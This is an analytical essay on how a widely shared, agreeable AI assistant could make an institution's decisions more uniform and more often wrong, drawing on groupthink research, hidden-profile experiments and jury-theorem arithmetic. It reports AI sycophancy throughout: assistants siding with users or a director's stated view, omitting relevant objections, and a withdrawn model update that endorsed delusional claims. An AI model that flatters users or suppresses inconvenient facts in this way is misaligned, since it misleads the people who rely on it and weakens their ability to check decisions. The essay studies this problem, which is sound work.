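# Groupthink when a whole institution consults one agreeable AI model

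## What groupthink, sycophancy and monoculture mean, and how they could combine

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to put agreement ahead of a realistic look at the alternatives. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s in groups of people who advise one another. Many institutions now give all their staff the same AI assistant, and such assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking. Relying on a shared, agreeable assistant could make an institution's decisions more uniform, more confident and more often wrong.

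In this invented case, a committee of six at a health inspectorate has to decide whether to replace most visits to care homes with inspections by video. The briefing note makes it plain that the director favours the change. On Monday each member separately pastes the note into the inspectorate's AI assistant and asks whether the plan is sound. The six answers differ in wording, but all praise the savings in travel time and cite a pilot scheme in which recorded complaints fell by a third. On Thursday the members meet and find that they all agree, including one who began the week against the plan. They approve it in twenty minutes. Nobody mentions that visiting inspectors used to write down most of the complaints, so fewer visits would produce fewer recorded complaints whatever happened to the residents. One member, a former inspector, half noticed this on Monday but took the assistant's confident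 summary to mean that someone had already dealt with it.

Nobody in this story leaned on anybody. Whether it counts as groupthink depends on how strictly one takes the term.

### Janis's theory

William H. Whyte used the word "groupthink" in *Fortune* magazine in 1952, according to *Beware 'AI Think'*, a Corporate Board Member article that extends the idea to company boards using AI. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, later developed the theory. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that he arrived at it during a seminar on small groups, after wondering how President Kennedy and his advisers could have accepted the CIA's plan for the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis published an article on the theory in 1971, a book in 1972 and a revised edition in 1982.

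In an early draft of his article *Groupthink*, Irving Janis defines the term as the way people think when the search for agreement dominates a cohesive in-group so much that it tends to override realistic appraisal of other courses of action. Members suppress their doubts without intending to, unlike someone who cautiously keeps quiet for fear of punishment, because they have absorbed the group's norms and come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes.

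*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) lists the four conditions that the 1972 book said make groupthink more likely: a cohesive group, insulation from outside opinion, a leader who is not impartial, and no methodical procedure for making decisions. The 1982 edition added members who share an ideology, high stress from an external threat, and low self-esteem. Tests have supported only parts of the theory, but textbooks often present it as established fact, as Aldag (2022) complained in *Groupthink*.

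Janis also named eight symptoms, and illustrated them from American policy disasters:

1. An illusion of invulnerability. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel learned that the Navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, and joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu.
2. Collective rationalisation. In 1964 some of President Johnson's policy-makers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring North Vietnam to the table. When someone asked what would happen if they did not, the answer was another four weeks.
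3. Belief in the group's own morality. Senator Fulbright put his misgivings about the Cuban invasion to Kennedy's group, and the president moved to the next item without asking for reactions.
4. Stereotypes of opponents. Kennedy's advisers supposed that obsolete bombers could wipe out Castro's air force in one surprise attack.
5. Direct pressure on doubters. Johnson greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."
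6. Self-censorship. Arthur Schlesinger objected strongly to the invasion in a memorandum and then barely spoke up in the meetings.
7. An illusion of unanimity. Members took silence for assent, while Kennedy and his two most senior secretaries in fact held widely differing assumptions about the plan.
8. "Mindguards", members who appoint themselves to keep unwelcome information out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group.

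An AI assistant could plausibly produce three of these. The clearest is the illusion of unanimity, although in a different form. Kennedy's advisers only seemed to agree, while the inspectorate's committee does agree but wrongly believes its six members reached that view independently.

An AI model can easily rationalise a decision because it can write a fluent justification for almost any plan on request. TechTarget gives the example of a chief executive who asks a model to make the case for buying a fast-growing company. An advocate of the deal has chosen the evidence, the chief executive has asked for a justification instead of an evaluation, and the resulting figures make the assumptions look more precise than they are.

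An assistant could filter out unwelcome information without anyone acting as a mindguard. Rusk knew what he was holding back, but when an assistant's answer omits a crucial objection, perhaps nobody in the institution will know that anything is missing.

The other five symptoms don't fit an AI assistant well. Pressure on doubters depends on colleagues being able to damage one another's standing, and an assistant is not a member of the group who can mock them. Self-censorship requires a person with something to lose or a loyalty to protect. Invulnerability, moral superiority and contempt for opponents are beliefs that a group holds about itself and its rivals. An assistant may repeat these beliefs if they appear in the briefing note, but the group has to hold them first.

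So on a strict reading, the inspectorate's committee does not have groupthink. Its members' agreement did not come from cohesion or a wish to keep the peace, and six strangers could have reached the same conclusion. The distinction matters because a remedy for social pressure, such as a secret ballot, would not help six people who have sincerely made the same mistake.

### Why assistants tend to agree

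An AI assistant is built on a language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text to repeatedly predict the next word. Developers need further training to turn this model into an assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on general text, then on chosen examples of instructions and good responses, so that it learns to answer rather than just continue a passage. They then train it on human approval by having people compare pairs of answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer.

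Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user already thinks or wants to hear over what is accurate. The standard explanation points to the approval stage of training, in which developers usually train a second model to predict which answer a person would pick, then train the first model to maximise the predicted score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can go wrong. If people prefer answers that accept their premises, even false ones, the scoring model learns the rule of thumb that agreement is good, and training against that score exaggerates it. People have some reason to prefer such answers. Fortune (2026) observed that few users go looking for false information, but many might appreciate, in the moment, a chatbot that makes them feel better about a wrong choice.

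In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The updated model endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI withdrew it after four days. The company explained that the ratings had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The standard explanation is probably too simple, though. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. After instruction training, the models' sycophancy was already at least 92% of its level after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. On a test of opinions, where the user describes their beliefs and the model chooses between two stances, one model sided with the user 71% of the time before any instruction training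 and 92% after. Leading commercial assistants are much larger than these models, so the proportions may not apply to them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the human judgements themselves. Across three collections of comparisons, people chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection and 1.5 in another. The preference was often largest where the user was right, but among votes from a public website, the margin reached 23.4 points when the user's moral claim was mistaken. So approval training can teach a model to agree, but a developer who fixed only that stage would probably still have an agreeable model.

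Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation called for correction or qualification, since agreeing with a correct claim is no fault. They include cases where the model omits a relevant concern without explicitly agreeing, as happened with the complaints figure in the invented case. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy: flattering or affirming the user, and adopting the user's way of seeing a subject. A model can do the second without endorsing anything, for instance by describing a news story from the user's political side. This kind would be easy to miss in a policy brief.

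The context a model receives with a question can also make it more agreeable. Using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, Jain and colleagues found that a stored user profile was associated with a 45% rise in over-agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 33% rise from Claude Sonnet 4, but no significant change in GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Both studies tested profiles of individuals. An institution's assistant may also draw on shared context, meaning the instructions, documents and stored memory it uses when answering everyone there, and this could easily include a director's known preferences. It is reasonable to guess that shared context has a similar effect, but neither study tested this.

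### Monoculture inside one institution and across many

The term algorithmic monoculture comes from a comparison with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest across a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use it to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends it to similar models and datasets. This broader sense is more useful now that different companies sell similar assistants.

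Most of this literature is about many institutions sharing one system, typically to screen job applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can each have good reason to adopt the same, more accurate ranking of candidates, but together hire worse people than if both had relied on their own cruder judgements. Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics overstate the danger. He and Hedden point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. They accept that a variety of comparably good algorithms carries more information than any one of them. They reply that a single system could combine them all, though they are unsure whether this is feasible in practice.

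Staff within one institution sharing a model is different from several institutions sharing the same models, and either can happen without the other. Ten banks might each use a different model, which would keep variety in the market but reduce it within each bank. Or every bank might consult the same five models and have plenty of internal disagreement, but make the same mistakes as its rivals. The difference matters most for who could catch an error. An auditor or a neighbouring authority may still spot the problem with the complaints figure if only the inspectorate uses its assistant, but perhaps nobody will if they all use it.

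Errors are also shared less closely than in hiring software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the classic worry as errors becoming perfectly correlated across institutions, which fits a fixed scoring rule. Colleagues who type their own questions into a chat assistant will get answers that vary with the wording, and to some extent by chance, so their errors may be strongly correlated but not identical.

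### What has to be true for the fear to be right

Four things have to hold together before the inspectorate's bad week becomes a general danger.

1. The model gives different people the same answers, or at least the same errors. Identical answers do no harm when they are right. The damage comes from correlated errors, mistakes that tend to occur together, on the same questions and in the same direction.
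2. The model leans towards the view of the person asking, or towards the leader's. Without this, a shared assistant would still spread its own mistakes, but it would have no particular tendency to protect a favoured plan.
3. People adopt what it tells them. A committee that skims the answers and then argues from its own experience is safe from the assistant's errors, and gets no benefit from it either.
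4. The group's usual checks fail to catch the mistake.

The older theory is most useful for the last of these. Janis's proposed remedies included setting several groups to work on the same question under different leaders, having members discuss it with trusted associates, inviting outside experts, and appointing a devil's advocate. Most of these work by bringing in someone who does not share the group's blind spot. If the second group, the associate and the expert have all consulted the same assistant on the question, the institution can apply every remedy and learn nothing new. The Gradient Institute notes that in oversight generally, people take agreement between different parties as a sign of reliability, but shared failures very easily produce such agreement. The commentary *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* adds that a team can usually feel groupthink building, because someone senior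 pushes and others go quiet, whereas a team that has merely consulted the same model gets no such warning. This is opinion rather than a finding, but it describes the invented committee well.

Even if all four hold, the committee's decisions should be compared with those it would have made unaided. Committees also make bad decisions without AI, as Kennedy's advisers did when they backed the Bay of Pigs invasion. A model that is right more often than the people it advises could leave an institution better off on average, even though the model's remaining mistakes would be repeated across the institution.

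Agreeableness is also in tension with sameness, because a model that agrees with everyone ought to preserve people's differences or widen them, which is the opposite of groupthink. *The Agreement Trap* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2025) describes asking an assistant to choose between three options and receiving enthusiastic support for every one. If three colleagues had each favoured a different option and asked alone, they would have come to the meeting more divided. Similarly, if two members of the inspectorate's committee rate the video plan at 30 and 70 out of 100, and an assistant moves each of them ten points further in the direction they already lean, their ratings become 20 and 80 and the gap grows from 40 to 60.

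Most experts also expect AI advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) asked 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted this. Its experiment covered 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, and the assistant was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's starting view than against it. Yet among people with opposite leanings, those who had the assistant ended up making choices that were closer together than those who had none. This convergence isn't necessarily error, since people can converge on the truth. But the member who began the week against the video plan could well have come round after talking to an assistant that mostly took his side, though it is not obvious why.

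## How well the groupthink theory has held up in case studies and laboratory tests

Janis based his theory on a handful of disastrous decisions by American leaders, and those stories are still a large part of its appeal. The theory as a whole has done badly in later tests. Cohesion, which Janis put at the centre, predicts very little. A leader who pushes a preferred option and the lack of a methodical procedure, two other conditions on his list, have held up better. Separate experiments on how groups share facts explain many bad group decisions without relying much on loyalty or pressure.

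### The historical cases

After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy asked how he and his advisers could have been so stupid. Janis blamed their striving for agreement rather than stupidity, since the group included some exceptionally able people. As Esser recounts, Janis's 1972 book compared the Bay of Pigs and three other fiascoes (Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, and Vietnam) with two decisions he thought groups had handled well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example. But he had derived the theory from the original cases, so they can't also serve as a test of it.

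The Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions may not illustrate groupthink well. Declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that appeared in the 25 years after Janis proposed the theory suggest that the wish to keep the group together mattered less in both decisions than he supposed. Kennedy and Johnson seem to have judged their options mainly by the political consequences, especially the damage to their own reputations. If so, Kennedy might well have approved the landing even after a frank debate. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers a reading closer to Janis's, in which a "runaway norm" escalated inside both Kennedy's group and Nixon's.

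The space shuttle Challenger disaster became a standard example of groupthink after Janis's revised edition. NASA launched the shuttle on a cold morning in January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) found 88 statements relevant to groupthink in the presidential commission's report on the accident. Twice as many were evidence for groupthink as against it, and the ratio rose during the 24 hours before launch.

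Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, were not persuaded. None of the statements concerned cohesion, which the theory requires. Esser and Lindoerfer had no successful launch for comparison, and conceded that the defects they found might fit any theory of poor decision-making. Even the rise in the final day could simply reflect a group converging on an answer before a deadline.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed a much slower process in 1996. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, they and their managers accepted a little more damage as normal, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. On this account, the important mistakes happened over years, mostly in meetings that followed the rules. A braver dissenter on the evening before the launch would have had to challenge a standard of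 acceptable risk that the whole organisation had already adopted.

The US Senate intelligence committee used the word "groupthink" in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence on Iraq. It concluded that the agencies shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and played down contrary evidence. Analysts also built new assessments on older ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. This use of the word leaves out most of what Janis meant, because thousands of people in separate agencies are not a cohesive in-group. Of these cases, this is still the closest to the worry about a shared AI assistant, because the agencies' agreement looked like independent confirmation but was partly the same assumption repeated.

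### Turning the cases into data

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) made the most ambitious attempt to test the theory on historical cases. They studied ten cases, Janis's seven and three more that he had suggested might qualify. For each case, they used a method called a Q-sort. Coders took the viewpoint of writers who had described the decision and ranked a fixed set of statements about the group's behaviour by how well each one fit. The team then compared the resulting profile with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making.

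According to Esser, all seven of Janis's cases fit the categories he had given them. Of the three new cases, Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany matched groupthink. President Ford's rescue of the crew of the Mayaguez, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized, did not, and neither did President Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. Carter's mission was a disaster, so a group can evidently fail badly without fitting Janis's pattern.

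The seven matches are weaker evidence than they look because the coders relied on accounts by writers who knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer a bad process. This problem may also affect the best support for the last step in Janis's theory, that defective decision-making makes bad outcomes more likely. That support is a study of 19 international crises by Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), which found that decisions with more procedural defects had worse results for American interests.

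Tetlock's team also estimated which conditions led to which results, and found that the search for agreement was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures but only weakly linked to cohesion and a stressful situation. McCauley (1989) reached a similar view with a simpler method. He reanalysed eight decisions, splitting the missile crisis into a hasty choice to respond with force and a careful choice of a naval blockade. He counted all eight groups as cohesive but only six as showing groupthink, so cohesion did not predict which groups showed it. The best predictors were isolation from outside opinion, a leader who promoted a favourite option, and members with similar backgrounds.

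Even this success is modest. Aldag and Fuller left out the conditions common to every case and counted how often the remaining six were present in McCauley's decisions. They were present 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions, and 5 out of 12 in the others. Watergate accounted for six of the 21. Without it, the conditions were present 15 times and absent 15 times in the groupthink decisions.

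Neck and Moorhead's (1992) study of the jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking is more encouraging for anyone designing a procedure. Five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink were present, but the jury showed none of the symptoms. It had no leader pushing a verdict, and it worked methodically. Neck and Moorhead credited mostly the methodical procedure.

### Laboratory tests

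Unlike historical case studies, experiments can vary one condition and hold the rest steady. Matie Flowers (1977) gave teams of undergraduates a problem about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some teams consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams with the first kind of leader suggested fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members knew one another made no difference.

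Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of this kind, and cohesion generally did not have the effect Janis predicted. Fodor and Smith (1982) found no effect of cohesion. Leana (1985) found the opposite effect, with more self-censorship in non-cohesive groups. Turner and colleagues (1992) also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, although those groups were more confident and thought their decisions less risky, as Janis would have expected. Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled nine studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, but they found some signs of harm in large groups whose members were bound by personal liking instead of commitment to the task.

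Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that these experiments barely created cohesion, since telling students that their personalities match is a poor substitute for years in the same cabinet. But cohesion also predicted decisions poorly in the historical groups, whose members had worked together for years. Researchers even disagreed about which of those groups were cohesive. Raven (1974) found that loyalty to Nixon held the Watergate group together, though its members had little liking for one another. Janis replied that the inner circle of five was cohesive when it made the crucial decisions.

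The theory's claims about leadership held up better. In Leana's experiment, groups whose leaders stated a preference early discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's solution, though members privately agreed with it less. Richardson (1994) found that groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mentioned fewer facts. There were exceptions. For example, Moorhead and Montanari (1986) found that promotional leaders discouraged dissent, yet their groups considered more alternatives.

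The evidence on procedures is more limited. Three of four studies gave some support to the idea that poor procedures do harm. In one of them, Kameda and Sugimori (1993) found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

Aldag and Fuller object that the leadership result is close to true by definition, since a group will explore fewer alternatives if its leader stops people exploring them. This seems right about the number of solutions groups proposed, but less so about the number of facts they mentioned. Flowers gave each member some information that the others lacked, as did Fodor and Smith, so observers could check how much of it came out. Members shared less of it when the leader was directive or had a strong need for power. These experiments don't establish that the groups then made worse decisions. Flowers didn't measure decision quality.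 Richardson did, but Esser lists no effect of leadership on quality in that study.

Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested all of groupthink theory, and none whose results fully supported it. The experiments relied on students making hypothetical decisions. Park (2000) later tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a role-playing experiment. Aldag reports that two held up, while seven relationships were significant in the direction opposite to the one predicted. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the model and judged that researchers had adequately tested only a few.

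Fuller and Aldag (1998), in *Organizational Tonypandy*, went further and called the whole episode unfortunate for research on groups. They accused knowledgeable people of failing to speak out against a popular but mistaken belief. In 2005, the psychologist Robert Baron argued that the symptoms are real and occur in far more groups than Janis envisaged, including groups without the conditions Janis thought necessary. Baron's account therefore abandons most of Janis's explanation of when the symptoms occur.

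### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

Baron's view leaves open why ordinary groups go wrong so often. Part of the answer comes from experiments on hidden profiles, tasks whose best answer emerges only if members pool facts that each holds alone. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives a compact example, in which three people choose between two candidates:

| | All the facts together | What each person knows |
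|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 6 for, 3 against | 2 for, 3 against |
| Candidate B | 3 for, 6 against | 3 for, 2 against |

Suppose three people are choosing between A and B. All three know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only two of A's six strengths and two of B's six weaknesses, with no overlap. Each therefore prefers B, although the full set of facts clearly favours A. If they vote before sharing what they know, they will all choose wrongly, even though no one has deferred to anyone else.

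*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether discussion leads groups to pool information that only some members hold. Groups of four students were asked to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good, four bad and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral ones.

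1. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read only two of A's eight good attributes but all four of the bad ones.
2. Within the groups with divided facts, there were two versions. In one, everyone's facts favoured B. In the other, two members' facts favoured B and two members' facts favoured C, which Stasser and Titus expected to provoke a more searching discussion.
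3. Members recorded a private preference, discussed the candidates and reached a group decision. The researchers had warned all of them that colleagues might hold information they had not seen.

The right answer, A, was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups whose members all had every fact, but by only 18% of the 38 groups whose members each had some of the facts. Where each member's share of the facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards, so discussion made the error more common. Disagreement did not help either. Groups split between B and C chose A slightly less often than groups that leaned towards B from the start, though the difference was not significant. All seven groups that chose A from divided facts happened to include at least two members who already favoured it.

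Stasser and Titus explained the failure by what comes up in conversation. People tend to mention facts that support their current preference, and a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, independently of the others. A fact that only one member knows will come up 30% of the time. The chance that nobody mentions a fact all four know is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so that fact will come up about 76% of the time, even if it is no more important.

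Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles in a meta-analysis. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a gap of about two standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that these groups were also eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts. If that figure is an odds ratio, as it usually is in this kind of analysis, a group that would succeed 80% of the time with all the facts shared would succeed about 33% of the time with the facts divided.

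In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members talked more about facts they all knew, but the quality of their decision depended only on how much they discussed facts that not all of them knew. If a directive leader keeps facts like these from coming out, the leader probably makes decisions worse, though the leadership experiments did not show this directly.

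Social motives may play some part. Stasser and Titus required their groups to reach a consensus, and thought members might feel obliged to argue for their own candidate. But later experiments found a similar bias in people working alone, who judge new facts in light of their existing preference. The researchers estimated that almost half of groups would miss the best answer even if members exchanged every relevant fact.

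Familiarity can even help a group, although Janis would have predicted more trouble among friends. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included friends did best when each member held clues the others lacked. Strangers tended to add up their individual opinions, while people who knew one another pooled their information.

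### What carries over to an AI adviser

Having staff who barely know each other may not protect an institution from the risks of a shared assistant. The better-supported findings are about who speaks first and which facts are discussed, and an assistant that everyone consults before a meeting could affect both.

In the invented health inspectorate, the director's preference was in the briefing note, and the assistant then gave each member a well-argued version of it in private. This resembles a leader stating a view early, as in Leana's experiment, but Leana's students went along with their leader while privately agreeing less, which looks partly like deference. Nobody needs to please an assistant, so it would have to change minds by persuasion, which none of these experiments tested.

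The effect on shared facts is easier to predict. All six members had read about the fall in complaints in their private consultations, but only the former inspector knew why it was misleading. If each member had the same 30% chance of mentioning a fact they knew, the fall would come up in 88% of meetings and the reason to distrust it in 30%.

The same mechanism could help the institution. If each member gave the assistant their own notes before the meeting, it could show everyone the former inspector's point. This would help only if they took the point seriously, and people tend to discount facts that go against their existing preferences. An assistant that shares the user's leaning is unlikely to correct this.

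## Mathematical models of many people sharing one adviser

A shared assistant can improve the judgment of every member of a group and still make the group's decisions worse. The arithmetic behind this dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed how reliable a majority can be if its members make mistakes independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is right. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists its assumptions: every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and no member's vote depends on another's or on a common outside influence. Under these assumptions, for groups with an odd number of members, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and that probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

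If each member is right 70% of the time and members make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three members is right 78% of the time, a vote of five 84%, and a vote of nine 90%. The vote of nine is wrong only when at least five members err on the same question, which seldom happens when their mistakes are independent.

If all nine members instead copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each member's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the committee's falls from 90% to 80% because all nine now give the same answer. Copying makes the committee more accurate only if the assistant is right more than about 90% of the time.

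The break-even point depends on the group's size and its members' accuracy, and large groups of competent people can lose the most accuracy. A panel of three gains slightly from the same assistant, because its own majority is right only 78% of the time. A committee of nine whose members are each right 60% of the time gains more, because its unaided majority is right 73% of the time.

The theorem also overstates the accuracy of a committee without an AI adviser, since colleagues are rarely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two main assumptions, independence and competence, are in basic tension. If colleagues have all read the same briefing note, their errors may be independent once the note's influence is taken as given. But if the note is misleading, each of them could be worse than chance on that question, and adding members would then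 make the majority less reliable. So the fair comparison is between staff who share an assistant and staff who already share training, documents and a director.

Copying distorts a committee's confidence even more than its accuracy. Nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only about 4% of questions. When they were, they would be right 99.95% of the time, according to a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). Nine members who all copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time are unanimous every time and wrong one time in five. Unanimous votes from the two committees would look the same. The paper cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated evidence as independent.

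Their work also suggests checking how often a committee splits. If nine members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, at least two will dissent on about 80% of questions. A committee that rarely splits may be relying on a common source, although easy questions also produce agreement.

### Copying some of the time

Few people copy an assistant on every question. Karge describes an older model that allows for partial copying. An "opinion leader" has no vote, but each voter follows the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the leader is the 80% assistant and the voters are the committee of nine, the results are as follows:

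| How often each member copies the assistant | How often each member is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 90.1% |
| 10% of the time | 71% | 90.6% |
| 20% of the time | 72% | 89.6% |
| 50% of the time | 75% | 83.0% |
| Always | 80% | 80.0% |

A little copying does no harm here and even helps slightly. Two members share the assistant's mistake through copying only if both copied it. Karge shows that when the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between two votes is the square of the copying rate. Copying a tenth of the time produces a correlation of only 0.01, while copying half the time produces 0.25. Each member's own accuracy rises in direct proportion to the copying rate, so the gain in accuracy comes before most of the harm from correlated votes.

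If members are right 70% of the time on their own, a large organisation's accuracy changes abruptly when they copy the assistant about 29% of the time. At a copying rate of 20%, each member still has a 56% chance of voting correctly when the assistant is wrong, so a big enough group will outvote it. At 50%, that chance is 35%, and adding members makes the wrong result more certain. Above the 29% threshold, a very large group is right almost exactly as often as its assistant.

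The model assumes that people copy the assistant at random. If staff mostly consult it on questions they know little about, the judgments they give up are worth less, and the committee could tolerate more copying than the table suggests. The committee could tolerate less if staff copied most on the hard questions where the assistant also tends to fail.

### Why hiring more analysts barely helps

Many institutional questions, such as what a project will cost, call for an estimate instead of a vote. The usual remedy for uncertainty is to average several analysts' estimates. How well this works depends on how correlated the analysts' errors are.

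Let n analysts each make an estimate, and let σ² be the variance of each analyst's error, meaning its average squared size when the estimates are right on average. Let r be the average correlation between two analysts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average estimate is then:

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, the variance falls to σ²/n, so each new analyst helps. If r is 1, it stays at σ² however many analysts there are. The effective number of advisers is the number of fully independent analysts whose average would be equally precise:

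n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 200 analysts with an average correlation of 0.3, this is 200 / 60.7, or about 3.3.

Each error can be split into a shared part, which accounts for 30% of the variance, and a private part, which accounts for the rest. Averaging cancels the private parts, because some analysts are too high where others are too low. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging does not reduce it. The effective number can therefore never exceed 1/r, which is 3.33 here. The first ten analysts provide 2.7, and doubling the staff from 200 to 400 adds about 0.02.

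In money terms, suppose each analyst's cost estimate is typically off by £10 million. The average of ten analysts' estimates is then typically off by £6.1 million, and the average of 200 by £5.5 million. A manager who believed the 200 were independent would expect an error of £0.7 million, and so would think the estimate nearly eight times as precise as it was. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

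Reducing the correlation between analysts helps far more than adding analysts. Ten analysts with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and they provide more information than 200 analysts with a correlation of 0.3. Correlation also limits how much a panel of AI advisers can add. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI models provided roughly as much information as two independent votes.

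Sharing an assistant can still help an institution when it lowers the effective number, because the assistant may also reduce the size of everyone's errors. Suppose it halves each analyst's typical error to £5 million but makes all their errors identical. The effective number drops from 3.3 to 1, yet the institution's typical error falls from £5.5 million to £5 million, partly because the analysts already shared many of their errors and had little independence to lose.

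The formula is less exact for votes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats a correlated majority vote as roughly an independent one with fewer voters. By that approximation, if 200 voters are each right 70% of the time and their votes have a correlation of 0.3, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If the same correlation came from copying an equally accurate leader, the majority would be right only about 70% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, explains that these results can differ because correlations between pairs of voters do not determine how often all of them are right together, even when there are only three.

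Asking one model the same question many times has a similar limit. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the most common answer ends up correct only on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct. More attempts remove random errors but not the model's consistent mistakes. On open-ended problems, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the right answers agree and the wrong ones differ from each other.

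### When a better tool leaves every firm worse off

In the committee of nine, copying harms the group only if the assistant is less accurate than the majority it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a different harm, which depends on firms competing for the same candidates. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that is the same for both firms.

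For example, firms might be choosing among three candidates, one outstanding and two who would add almost nothing. Each firm's own ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared tool does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring that candidate under the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

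| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the shared tool | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.8% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 44.2% if neither had adopted it. If the shared tool ranks that candidate last, both firms miss that person. With separate rankings, the firm that hires second can still correct the first firm's mistake.

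Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can both choose a shared ranking tool that is more accurate than their own rankings, yet make worse hires overall than if each had used its own. Such a tool exists, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm ahead of it has a less accurate ranking.

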